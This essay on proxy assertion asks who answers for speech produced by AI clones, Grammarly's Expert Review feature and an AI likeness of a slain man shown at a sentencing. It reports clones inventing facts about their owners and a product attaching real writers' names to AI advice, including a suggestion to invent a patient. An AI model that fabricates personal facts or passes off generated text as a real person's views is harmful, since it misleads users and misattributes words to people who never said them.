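### Asserting something through someone else

In March 2017, after Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis issued a prepared denial, and a reporter wrote that Obama had asserted it through Lewis. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig explains this as proxy agency, in which one party's action counts as another's. If you give a friend power of attorney to sell your house and she signs the papers while you are abroad, you have sold your house.

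Ludwig's explanation relies on John Searle's idea of a status function, which something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. A piece of wood is a rook in chess, for example, only because both players treat it as one. Lewis's words committed Obama because Obama had authorised him to speak, and because the audience knew Lewis was a spokesman and understood how spokesmen work. The arrangement is meant to commit the principal just as if he had made the statement himself.

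On this account, neither man made an ordinary assertion. Obama did nothing when Lewis spoke, and could have been asleep. Lewis only represented Obama as making the denial, without vouching for it himself. If a president's spokesman repeats a denial the president knows is false, Ludwig holds the president responsible for the falsehood, even if the spokesman doesn't believe it either.

A spokesman who says "I" means himself, so Lewis had to refer to Obama by name. A clone's "I" is supposed to refer to the principal. In this respect, Khan's speech was more like a letter read aloud than a spokesman's statement. Ludwig distinguishes proxy assertion from written messages and recordings.

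Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea of a proxy to machines when the best examples were systems that gave driving directions. He imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for whole wheat flour. The father can't remember the brands or prices, so he leaves those details to her. She has to speak well enough to buy the flour, but if anyone asks why the family bought whole wheat, he has to answer. Nickel thinks a machine can similarly supply the content of a message, while the message's force (what the words do, such as assert or promise) traces back to whoever deployed the machine. He allows that the force may also trace back to nobody.

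Nickel saw that a principal could abuse this arrangement. For example, an airline whose automated system sold tickets at last week's prices could claim that the sales did not reflect its intentions and so did not bind it. He expected legal and institutional rules to partly settle whom a machine speaks for.

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel propose that artificial speakers typically act as proxies for their creators. One of their examples is a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. As Williams and Bayne describe the case, the department implicitly endorses everything the system issues, so officers don't have to approve each notice.

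Another philosopher, Chirag Arora, extends the proxy account to talking clocks and thermometers. This is odd, but I don't think it is absurd, because a recorded warning on a station platform is surely the railway's assertion. The clock is a harder case, because its maker doesn't know what time it is when you press the button. The maker can endorse the mechanism, but that is not obviously the same as endorsing each thing it produces.

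### Reading a script and improvising

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, but they distinguish a proxy who reads out a script, and is only a conduit, from one who is free to interpret the principal. A proxy who interprets makes her own claims about what the principal believes, and others can sanction her if those claims are unwarranted. Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction a current chatbot in this way.

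Williams and Bayne use this distinction to pose a dilemma for anyone who explains chatbots as proxies. If a chatbot is a conduit, the theory leaves out how much the chatbot contributes to the conversation. If it interprets, it needs the same understanding and attitudes as an asserter, and the proxy theory was attractive because it seemed not to require them.

Khan's speech is a fairly easy case because the voice software plainly just relayed his message. But Baldeo's clone improvised, so according to the second half of the dilemma, it made a claim about Baldeo, or would have if it could make claims.

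I think there is a position between the two, based on Ludwig's example of the rook. Ludwig himself reserves the role of spokesperson for someone who acts intentionally, which may exclude chatbots. But a rook understands nothing, and moving it still counts as a move because the players accept it as one. A family could likewise agree that whatever the clone writes about curfews counts as the mother's word, without the clone having to believe anything about her. The drawback is that its answers would commit her even when it got her views wrong, just as someone who agrees to settle a matter by drawing lots has to accept the result even though it doesn't express her opinion.

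Williams and Bayne also point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no evident principal. The father is responsible for what the girl says in the shop, and the department is responsible for its fines, but nobody is obviously responsible for an answer ChatGPT gives a stranger about medieval tin mining.

A clone bears its principal's name, but that solves this problem for only some of its answers. If Baldeo's son had asked his mother's clone for help with chemistry homework, the answer would have come from the general training of OpenAI's model, and it is hard to believe that his mother would have been asserting it. Human spokespeople also move in and out of their role. Ludwig notes that a press secretary who jokes with a reporter is speaking for herself, and listeners can usually tell. A clone uses the same voice for jokes, chemistry and family rules, so listeners have to judge by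 the subject.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a further objection, arguing that people owe the commitments they take on in speech to one another as speakers. If so, naming a chatbot's owner as the responsible party still leaves the user without a fellow speaker who owes them those commitments. This is a serious problem when the owner has never heard of the user, but much less serious in Baldeo's family, where the boy could ring his mother and ask whether she had meant it.

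The problem returns when one person's clone has a large audience. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he lets it talk to his staff of more than 1,000 because he cannot meet them all himself. For the same reason, he can hardly follow up on what it has told each of them.

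### Endorsing sentences in advance

Anyone who authorises a clone to speak for them endorses sentences it hasn't yet produced. Ludwig's account of spokespeople who choose their own words suggests how far that endorsement can extend. In 2015 Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, said in an interview that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State, and described the first. A journalist could fairly report that the Obama administration had asserted, through her, that it had a plan in several stages, but it would be silly to report that the administration had asserted something about what Harf thought. Ludwig concludes that the principal, here the administration, is committed to the gist of what the spokesperson says, as far as the principal intended to convey it, and may disavow finer details.

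A sentence the principal did not foresee can therefore still be her assertion if it follows straightforwardly from something she meant to convey. Suppose Baldeo's rules require her son to be home by ten on school nights, and her clone tells him that half past ten on Tuesday is too late. That is her assertion, even though she never thought about that Tuesday. But if the clone infers from the tone of her messages that she disapproves of his friend Marcus, and tells him so, she has not asserted it, even if it is true.

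She could try to endorse more than this by telling her son, "I stand by whatever it tells you." Ludwig mentions in a footnote that a principal can authorise someone to commit them to things they never intended, as a general power of attorney does. So a blanket endorsement has some effect, but how much depends on what sort of sentence the clone produces.

Authorising a clone in advance can achieve a great deal when the clone makes decisions, because people can hand over the power to decide. When the clone makes a claim of fact, Baldeo can promise to take the blame if it is false and to defend or withdraw it when her son asks. These are the two commitments in Marsili's definition of assertion. But the definition also requires her to present the particular claim as true, and she can't do that before she knows what the claim is. Endorsing all the clone's factual answers in advance is closer to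 a manufacturer's guarantee than to an assertion.

The police department is a possible counterexample. It might send a notice that a car was travelling at 48 miles an hour, and most people would call this the department's assertion, although no officer saw the car. But the department chose one narrow kind of claim, and it can test the cameras it relies on. Advance endorsement seems to work for facts when the principal knows what kind of fact to expect and has good reason to trust the source. A mother's clone that answers questions about her youth may have no source for its answers.

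### A fact about her past and a permission

Baldeo's clone, speaking as her, might give her son two more answers. If he asks when she first travelled alone, it might reply, "I was sixteen when I took a train to another city by myself." If he asks about Friday, it might reply, "You can stay out until eleven."

If the train journey is in the documents she uploaded, the clone is relaying her own testimony. If it isn't, the model may well give an age anyway. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) observed this sort of invention in *Social Media Clones*. They made clones of six social media users by giving GPT-4 a hundred messages from each, and had three friends of each user chat with the clone for five minutes. When one friend asked a clone what was the worst film it had ever watched, it named *The Room*, a very popular answer online. The friend knew the clone's owner had never seen it, but someone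 who knew the owner less well would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Baldeo's authorisation cannot make such a sentence true. If she was nineteen when she took the train, the clone's answer is false no matter who endorses it. If she was sixteen but had never told the clone, the answer is right by luck, and her son still hasn't learned it from her memory. Her endorsement only means that someone has to correct the mistake.

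The answer about Friday is different because a permission doesn't describe anything. When a parent with the authority to decide says that a child may stay out until eleven, saying so makes it true. Parents often give this power to other people. If a babysitter in charge of bedtime allows an extra half hour, a child who stays up for it isn't disobeying anyone, even though the parents never considered it. If Baldeo had given her clone the same power, its "yes" would be a real permission, even on a night when she would have refused.

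The mother seems to have set up the clone only to give advice. If so, its answer about Friday is a prediction that she would agree, and her son still has to ask her. He seems to have understood it this way too, since he asked the clone how to get his mother's permission to go to the coffee shop in Chicago, not whether he could go.

### What the law of agency adds

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on a principal's behalf with legal effect. Lawyers have long dealt with agents who exceed their instructions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it done. The agent has apparent authority if an outsider dealing with the agent reasonably believes that the agent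 has authority, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

This scheme applies to a chatbot only by analogy. The Institute regarded computer programs as their users' instruments, not as agents, and courts don't hear disputes about family curfews. But the distinction between the two kinds of authority clarifies the permission quite well.

Suppose Baldeo told the clone never to let her son stay out past ten, but told her son, "While I'm away, go by what it tells you." The clone then says he can stay out until eleven. It had no actual authority to allow this, but it had apparent authority because of what she told the boy, and she can't fairly punish him for coming home at five to eleven. If she had only told him to ask it for advice, he would not have that excuse, however confident its answer sounded. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have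 authority, so the fact that a clone sounds exactly like its principal is not evidence that the principal has authorised it to decide anything.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means accepting it afterwards. Baldeo might read the conversation on Thursday and tell her son that eleven is fine. Ratification generally gives the act the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The principal normally has to know the important facts, and must accept the whole act or none of it. If the clone had allowed eleven o'clock and promised him a lift home, she couldn't hold him to eleven but refuse to give him the lift.

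Ludwig's account of endorsement after the fact is more modest. A principal who endorses a proxy's improvised words stands behind them as if she had specifically intended them, but her endorsement doesn't make it true that she intended them at the time. This seems to me the better view for assertions. If Baldeo confirms on Thursday that she was sixteen when she took the train, she tells her son so on Thursday, and if he had repeated the story to a friend on Wednesday, he was passing on a chatbot's guess.

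Silence can amount to endorsement. Ludwig suggests that this may be the default in many settings, provided the principal clearly knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to object. If Allaire read a conversation in which his clone told an engineer that a project was safe from cuts, and he did nothing, the engineer could fairly hold him to that assurance. But if he never saw the conversation, the engineer can infer nothing from his silence. A principal whose clone holds hundreds of conversations will be silent about nearly all of them, having never seen them.

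### Correcting a clone

A principal can reject her clone's words by disavowing or retracting them. Disavowing them means denying that they were ever hers, on the grounds that the clone went beyond what she had authorised. If the disavowal is justified, she answers only for having deployed an unreliable stand-in. Retracting them means accepting that they were hers and taking them back, and she still has to answer for having misled people in the meantime.

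This gives principals a motive to disavow, and Ludwig shows how political spokespeople exploit it. An interviewer asked Trump's spokeswoman Sarah Huckabee Sanders whether Trump rejected Obama's denial about the phone tapping. She replied that she herself was "just not buying" it, but that she could not speak for the president on the matter. Viewers would naturally take her reply as the administration's view, but the administration could still deny that it was. A clone's owner could likewise take credit for its good answers and blame the model for its bad ones. It would be more honest to tell people beforehand which subjects the clone may speak on.

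Withdrawing the permission or correcting the story does not erase the earlier words. If Baldeo withdraws the permission at nine on Friday evening, her son should come home when he hears of it, but he was not disobeying her at half past eight. Similarly, in law, apparent authority can outlast actual authority until outsiders have reason to know that the actual authority has ended. So deleting the clone would not be enough unless she also told him. The story about the train, however, was false all along, so once she corrects it, he should give up anything he concluded from it, such as that she can hardly object to his going to Chicago alone.

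Liu and colleagues asked 14 potential clone owners what they would do if a clone behaved badly towards a friend. All expected to take responsibility and try to put things right, and most would contact the friend directly. The woman whose clone had named *The Room* thought she should take responsibility for choosing to use a clone and "apologize for the opinion expressed". The apology is slightly strange, since the opinion might never have been hers, but a considerate person would probably make it.

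The owners also placed some of the blame on the developers, but none on the clone. For human proxies, *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) sets out when the principal and the proxy are each responsible for their own contribution. When the proxy is a clone, either the developer bears the proxy's share of the responsibility or no one does.

The friends in the study were much less willing to bring up a clone's mistakes, and would mostly do so only if the mistake was serious and the friendship close. An owner might therefore be willing to correct her clone but never hear about its mistakes. Several friends also expected a clone to influence them more if they did not know the owner well, which is when they would be least able to notice an error. The participants were all between 19 and 34 and mostly discussed imagined situations, so they may behave differently when a real clone embarrasses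 them.

### What Khan and Baldeo have to answer for

Khan used the recording to assert what was in his notes. His supporters could take the speech as his position, but for the exact wording they had to trust the party's account of how it produced the text. He is responsible for the substance, and the party is responsible for anything it added.

Baldeo counts as having asserted that she values new experiences only if she had written something of the kind for the clone to use. The advice built on it was not her assertion, but it was still useful evidence about her, because it drew on her own messages and evidently worked. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong here, because her son had good reason to think that an appeal to new experiences would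 persuade his mother, whether or not she had agreed to take responsibility for that claim.

Sparrow and Flenady also worry that people will be held responsible for claims they never asserted, and owners of clones are especially at risk of this. If the clone had told the boy that he could go to Chicago alone, and he had gone, Baldeo would have been responsible for giving a 15-year-old a stand-in without explaining its limits, but it would have been false to say that she had said yes.

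## Grammarly's advice in the names of real writers

Unlike Baldeo, who built her own clone, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's newsletter in March 2026 that a company was selling editing advice under her name. The advice came from Expert Review, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly. Since August 2025, it had offered AI-written suggestions in the names of authors, journalists and academics, none of whom seems to have agreed to this. They included the novelist Stephen King and two people who had died, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist author bell hooks.

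### What users saw

Angwin's legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what users saw. When a user submitted a draft, Grammarly displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a summary of her career. Her name then appeared next to particular passages, with comments such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront." Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion and a note that it was "inspired" by her. A button inserted sample text into the draft.

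Angwin (2026) explains in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the comments appeared in bubbles like those colleagues leave in a Word document. One was on a news article about hospital websites that sent private health information to Facebook. It proposed replacing the article's first sentence with an anecdote about "Laura, a patient searching for relief from a chronic condition", who did not exist.

The technology journalist Casey Newton, who was on Grammarly's list himself, wrote the newsletter that alerted Angwin. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he describes trying the feature on a colleague's report about a protest. A comment under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, recommended opening with a sensory detail such as "a chant echoing off glass towers". An explanation underneath cited Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*.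 Another comment, under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher, suggested adding a digression. Newton often gets advice from the real Swisher and thought this was nothing like hers.

Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. It said that references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement" by them. Grammarly's sales page, *Expert Review*, promised something that "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side". Further down the sales page, an answer about whether using the feature was cheating said the suggestions were "generated by AI and inspired by how experts might approach your topic".

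### Withdrawal and lawsuit

Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, at first defended the feature. One of its vice presidents said the feature mentioned these experts because their works were "publicly available and widely cited", according to TechCrunch's *Grammarly's 'expert review' is just missing the actual experts*. The company then told Newton that experts could opt out by email. But there was no public list of the names, so most of the experts had no easy way to find out that the feature used theirs. Sagan and hooks were dead and could not opt out.

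On March 11, 2026, Superhuman announced that it was disabling Expert Review, and Angwin sued the same day. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and said the feature had been used very little, but called the legal claims "without merit".

Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. She believes there are at least several hundred such people. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling, a settlement or a dismissal.

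### What the comments claimed

"Sharpen the opening" is advice, and an instruction is neither true nor false, so it isn't an assertion on Marsili's definition. It does imply that the draft would be better with a sharper opening. Butlin and Viebahn disagree with Williams and Bayne about whether a chatbot can assert that in its own voice. The company could have adopted the claim by standing behind everything the model wrote, as the police department does with its automated fines. Instead it told users that they should decide whether a suggestion suited their text. Quite possibly nobody asserted that the opening needed work.

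Angwin's name adds the claim that she would give this advice, or at least that it comes from her work. The speaker behind this claim is much easier to identify. A model presumably wrote the comment, but "Applying ideas from" looks like a fixed template that people at the company wrote and the software completed with a name. The company showed it to users as a true description of what the product was doing, so users could fairly ask which ideas these were and where Angwin had published them. Grammarly did link to sources, but The Verge Today's *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026) describes the links as often broken or leading to pages with no advice about editing.

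Users might also have concluded that Angwin took part, either by reading the draft or by agreeing to the use of her name. No text on the screen quite stated this, though "finding experts to review your piece" came close. The bubbles strengthened the impression, because a name in such a bubble normally belongs to someone who has opened the document. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that including scholars in the tool "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". Superhuman has to answer for what its design suggested about Angwin, just as the man at the staff dinner had to answer for what he suggested about his colleagues, although he asserted nothing.

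It isn't clear how many people believed Angwin had taken part. The complaint alleges that the company designed the tool to make them believe it, but quotes no users. One customer on the sales page said the suggestions were "just like advice I'd gotten from a mentor", but this doesn't show that the customer thought a mentor had written them. Even if no user believed she had taken part, the company still said it was applying her ideas.

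The disclaimer did not address that claim. It denied affiliation and endorsement, so someone who found it would learn that Angwin had not taken part. They could still believe that the software had used her work to predict accurately what she would say.

### Why the name matters even when the advice is good

Hearers use a name to decide whose record to rely on and whom to go back to with questions. Suppose a student's teacher dislikes a change to her essay, but she keeps it because she thinks Angwin, a well-known investigative journalist, recommended it. If the teacher asks why, the student will refer him to Angwin, just as the library visitor in Nickel's example refers a challenger to Frost. But Angwin has never seen the essay and has no reasons to give for the change.

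A false name misdirects trust even if the advice is sound. "Clarify crowd-sourced method upfront" is sensible advice for someone writing up an investigation. A user who follows it and gets a better article will reasonably pay more attention to the next comment under the same name. If that comment is the one about Laura, the user may well assume that Laura is real, thinking that an experienced reporter would never propose inventing a patient. Angwin's record supports that reasoning, but it doesn't predict what the software will suggest.

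Using several names also makes any agreement among the comments look like much stronger evidence than it is, because one piece of software produced them all. A draft by Newton's colleague, for example, drew comments under the names of Carreyrou, Swisher and others. Agreement among several simulations of Ellen has the same problem.

Kaag thinks the company used scholars' names to make the feedback "feel more credible". Giving models expert roles did not generally make them more accurate on factual questions, and that result gives no reason to think that naming Angwin improved the editing suggestions. Misplaced trust can also harm Angwin because, as she points out in her complaint, a user who gets a bad grade after following the advice may blame her.

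### The interest in authorship

Angwin called the product "a deepfake of my mind" in a New York Times essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Deepfakes are synthetic images, videos or recordings of real people. Most explanations of why they are wrong appeal to harm, such as a ruined reputation or a deceived public. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them. A trespasser wrongs a landowner even if he damages nothing, because the owner has the authority to decide who may use the land. Kirkpatrick believes that people have a similar authority over their own image. He bases it on an interest in authorship, which means being the only one who originates the acts presented as one's own.

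His best example is a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A can do so, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50, and cashes it. B has received only what A owed him, but he has still wronged A, because it was for A to make the payment. Similarly, Angwin would still have a complaint even if she would have written "Sharpen the opening" on that draft, because it was for her to decide whether to say it.

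Defamation law does not protect this interest, because it deals with false statements that damage a person's reputation, and saying that an editor wants a sharper opening does no such damage. The Laura comment is more damaging, because inventing a patient for a news story would seriously breach a reporter's ethics. But Angwin did not sue for defamation. She relied mainly on the right of publicity, which gives people control over the commercial use of their identity.

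According to the complaint, a plaintiff suing under California's common-law version of this right must show that the defendant used her identity without consent and for its own advantage, and that she suffered an injury. She doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, so Angwin doesn't need to find a user who thought she had read their draft. New York's law also requires consent, in writing, before anyone uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. A court can hold a company responsible under these laws without first deciding who asserted what.

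The right of publicity is narrower than the interest in authorship because it usually applies only to commercial uses. If a student had offered the same tool online for free, Angwin might have had no claim, but Kirkpatrick's reasoning would still apply. The right also varies by state. In an essay excerpted by FlowingData (2026), Angwin notes that some states protect only celebrities or cover only advertising, and she calls for a federal law. She considers the existing proposals too narrow. One of them, the No Fakes Act, is aimed at realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance, not at the use of a name on a written comment.

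Courts have let similar claims over AI products proceed. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that the court where Angwin later sued refused to dismiss claims about AI copies of voices that were brought under the same New York statute. *Young v. NeoCortext*, by Knowing Machines, describes a California suit by a former reality television contestant against the maker of a face-swapping app. A judge declined to dismiss that suit in 2023. Neither ruling decided whether the claims should succeed, and they concerned voices and a face, which are much harder to separate from a person than a name is.

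Kirkpatrick's theory has the same limitation. He defends a right against the use of someone's face or voice as raw material for new performances. Angwin's complaint alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work, which would be roughly comparable. But Mehrotra said that the tool drew on public information from other companies' language models, so it may have done little more than put Angwin's name in a prompt. It is therefore doubtful that the company used her as raw material in Kirkpatrick's sense. The interest in authorship doesn't require such use, because a person can forge a letter knowing only the supposed writer's name. When a product uses Angwin's name, that interest depends on whether the product presents someone else's act as hers.

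### Imitation and parody

People have long imitated writers without asking them. Students write paragraphs in the style of Hemingway, and comedians parody Swisher's columns. An editor may tell a reporter, "Carreyrou would start with a scene." If this is acceptable, it is not obvious why a program should need permission to do the same.

Kirkpatrick accepts that painters and caricaturists don't need their subjects' consent. He says these artists interpret the person through their own skill and produce a work about the person, not an act presented as the person's own. He thinks a deepfake is different because an algorithm processes the person's own features. This distinction is harder to draw for text. A parodist who has read all of Swisher's columns has also processed them, and it would be strange if an obvious parody wronged her just because a model wrote the first draft.

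Newton admits that any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" without asking or paying him. He thinks Expert Review was worse, because Grammarly picked real people and made their names part of a subscription product, but he finds the difference "narrower than I'd like it to be". Users without a subscription could also see five suggestions a day, though Grammarly encouraged them to upgrade for more.

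In a podcast interview quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Natural Writer* (2026), Mehrotra defended the names as attribution, arguing that writers want credit when others use their work and that giving credit requires a name. He has a point, since critics could have accused the tool of plagiarism if it had taken a technique from *Bad Blood* without naming Carreyrou. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, who was also on the list, replied that asking a model to make something up and putting his name on it was not attribution. Credit has to refer to something the person did. Saying that "*Bad Blood* uses vivid sensory detail" gives Carreyrou credit that a reader can check, whereas putting Angwin's name on the Laura anecdote credits her with something she never wrote.

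Imitation has also always been less free in commerce than elsewhere. Anyone may do an impression of the singer Tom Waits at a party, but when Frito-Lay hired a singer to imitate him in a radio advertisement for corn chips, Waits sued and won. An appeals court largely upheld the award in 1992.

### What a clear label would change

Kirkpatrick doesn't think a disclaimer removes the wrong, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. That is convincing if the forger admits it afterwards, or where few people will see it. But if B writes a cheque from his own account and notes on it that A owes him £50, he has not forged anything. A label that readers see together with a comment can likewise prevent them from attributing the comment to Angwin. Unlike a labelled deepfake, which still uses a person's face, a labelled comment uses only her name, and it is hard to see how it would violate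 her interest in authorship.

Suppose Grammarly had put "AI suggestion, based on the opening of *Bad Blood*" in the bubble, with a working link and no reviewer's name. The user would have had no reason to think Carreyrou had read the draft. Grammarly would have been making a claim about his book, which it could have checked first, instead of a claim about what he would advise. Carreyrou might still object, on grounds of consent and money, that his reputation was helping to sell subscriptions. The label would not resolve that objection or settle how a court should treat a disclaimer in a defamation case.

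It also matters who chooses the name. Someone who asks a chatbot to answer as Judith Harrow has set up the pretence and knows that she is not involved. Grammarly's sales page said that users could type in the names of the experts they wanted, but when Newton tried the feature in March 2026, the software presented names to him and he could not choose a reviewer. Even a user who typed "Julia Angwin" might have assumed that a company promising "trusted expert reviewers" had made an arrangement with her.

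Parody is usually easy to recognize because it exaggerates. The comments in Expert Review were bland enough to have come from almost any editor, so nothing in them showed users that they were imitations, and the support page was too far from the comments to make this clear. The company chose the real names, put them in ordinary comment bubbles and used them to sell a service, so the product had little in common with the kinds of imitation that people accept.

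Asking permission would have avoided most of this. Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a chatbot made by the company Rebind. The chatbot quotes him verbatim and credits him, and he has a contract with Rebind. Like Khan, he decided what the chatbot would say in his name.

### Who answers for a comment signed "Julia Angwin"

Angwin asserted nothing in Expert Review, so she has nothing to retract. Superhuman asserted that the suggestions applied her ideas, and implied through the feature's design that she had taken part. It owes her and the users who relied on her name an answer for both, even if nobody asserted the advice itself, such as that a user's opening needed sharpening.

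A user may follow such a comment if it seems right on its merits, as they might follow an unsigned note. The comment is very weak evidence of what Angwin thinks about writing, and her articles would be a much better guide. If a reporter had clicked the button and published the story with Laura in it, they would have been accountable to readers for inventing a patient. The reporter could fairly have complained to Superhuman about the suggestion, but not to Angwin.

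## A dead man's statement to an Arizona court

Julia Angwin could object when Grammarly used her name, but Christopher Pelkey, a US Army veteran, was dead when a likeness of him addressed his killer in a Phoenix courtroom. Gabriel Paul Horcasitas had shot and killed him in November 2021 in a road rage confrontation at a traffic light, and a jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing on May 1, 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, told the judge that she had often imagined how her brother would address the court, then played a video of the likeness that lasted nearly four minutes.

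Wales wrote the script by hand and without AI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Her husband and his business partner created the face and voice. Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025) reports that they combined several AI tools with Pelkey's funeral photo and about four and a half minutes of video of him. They digitally trimmed his beard because it was causing technical problems, and they found his laugh especially hard to recreate.

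At the start of the script, the likeness introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". Wales then had it thank Pelkey's friends and family and address Horcasitas. "In another life, we probably could have been friends," it told him, and then, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives. I always have ..."

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I love that AI," and said, "I felt like that was genuine," as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He added that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today".

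Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the standard or "presumptive" term. Many reports called this the maximum. Arizona's range for the offence goes up to 21 years, but Lang could not exceed the presumptive term because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors.

Reports also differ on the sentence prosecutors sought. The ABA Journal, relying on a local television station, says that Lang gave a year more than they requested. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) says they asked for nine years, which would make Lang's sentence a year and a half longer than their request. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, also says that prosecutors asked for nine years, and that the defence asked for seven. Nine is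 therefore probably right. Lang remarked, "That's more than the State asked for," but prosecutors had also wanted Horcasitas to serve more than two years for endangerment afterwards. Lang let the two sentences run at the same time, so the total was shorter than their request.

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, had no warning of the video and didn't object to it. "I was like, 'Is this really happening? This is cringe,'" he told Sarah Martinson, whose *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) describes the hearing in detail. He filed a notice of appeal within hours. He later complained that Lang had found three mitigating factors, including remorse and a clean record, and had still imposed the presumptive term. Lamm inferred that the judge had in effect used the video as an aggravating factor. That doesn't quite follow, since a judge may find mitigating factors too weak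 to reduce a sentence. But on September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the manslaughter sentence because of the video, though it left the conviction in place.

### What the script left out

Pelkey's likeness never said "I forgive you" in the video, although some accounts, including *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), describe him as forgiving Horcasitas outright. Wales left the words out on purpose. She told Martinson that she thought her brother would have said, "I forgive you, dude," but that this was "a personal choice Chris would've had to make". She also didn't have the likeness ask for a particular sentence, because she knew that her brother believed in accountability but not how many years he would have wanted.

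Her caution makes sense, because "he would have forgiven you" is a claim that a sister can have good grounds for, while "I forgive you" is an act, like giving permission. Sarah Baldeo could have authorized her clone to let her son stay out late, but it is hard to see how anyone could delegate forgiveness for their own killing, and Pelkey had not delegated anything.

Leaving the words out made little difference to what people heard. If a man tells the person who shot him that he believes in forgiveness, listeners will assume he forgives that person, because the remark would otherwise have little point. Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. Lang heard "obvious forgiveness", and Jessica Gattuso, the lawyer for Pelkey's family, called the video "a message of forgiveness".

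Wales told NPR that she had not forgiven Horcasitas ("I'm not there yet"), and she wanted the longest possible sentence, so the message was not her own. In Goffman's terms, the software was the animator, Wales was the author, and the script presented her brother as the principal. But Pelkey had never taken the position the words stated. He was a figure in his sister's speech, as Tony was in Chopper's story, though she meant to honour him.

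Wales introduced the video as what her brother would have said, so it is fair to read her as asserting that he would have said something like it. She could defend this claim by describing his faith and how he had treated people, and others could blame her if she had made it up. "I still do" is harder to defend because it reports a dead man's attitude after his own killing. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that violent crime can change people's lifelong views. She said some people who had always supported the death penalty turned against it after a relative's murder.

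Lang treated the forgiveness as evidence of Pelkey's character, or at least as confirming what others had told him about it. Ten people had spoken at the hearing and nearly 50 had written statements. But Wales had written the script from her own knowledge of that character, so it could not independently confirm what she and the others had said. Lang partly acknowledged this when he told the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it". By adding "as you saw it", he correctly described the speech as the family's view of Pelkey. But when he referred to "his obvious forgiveness", he treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own act.

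### Words that no model chose

Grok's Epstein reply and the simulated opinions of Harrow and Ellen all raised the question of whether a language model can mean what it writes. In this case a person chose every word, but a realistic face and voice were enough to make it hard for the court to tell whose statement it was hearing.

Arizona's Supreme Court uses AI in nearly the opposite way. Two invented presenters, "Daniel" and "Victoria", explain its rulings on YouTube. According to Phoenix New Times, Chief Justice Ann Timmer asks ChatGPT to rewrite an opinion at an eighth-grade reading level. She edits the result, and the other justices may change it before they approve it. "It's our voice in better-looking people," Timmer said. A language model drafts much of the wording, but the justices are clearly the principals.

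According to Bot Mutiny, the sentencing court also heard Pelkey's own words, when his brother read out a statement Pelkey had written. The brother was only the animator, and Pelkey was both author and principal, so Pelkey had asserted what the court heard. Sellitti suggested to Martinson that the likeness could also have read something Pelkey himself had written about forgiveness.

### What a court means by testimony

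A victim impact statement tells a court how a crime has affected someone. It is testimony in philosophers' broad sense, but the word has a stricter meaning at a trial. A witness promises under oath to tell the truth, can face prosecution for lying, and generally must speak from personal knowledge. The opposing lawyer may then cross-examine her, which can expose a lie, a bad memory, a poor view of events or an ambiguous phrase.

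The hearsay rule protects this arrangement. Suppose a witness says, "My neighbour told me the van was red," and a lawyer offers this to prove the van was red. The jury would have to rely on the neighbour, who isn't there to answer questions, so the judge must exclude the remark unless an exception applies. One exception covers statements people made about the cause of their death when they believed they were dying. It lets a court hear from a dead victim, but only if the victim actually said the words.

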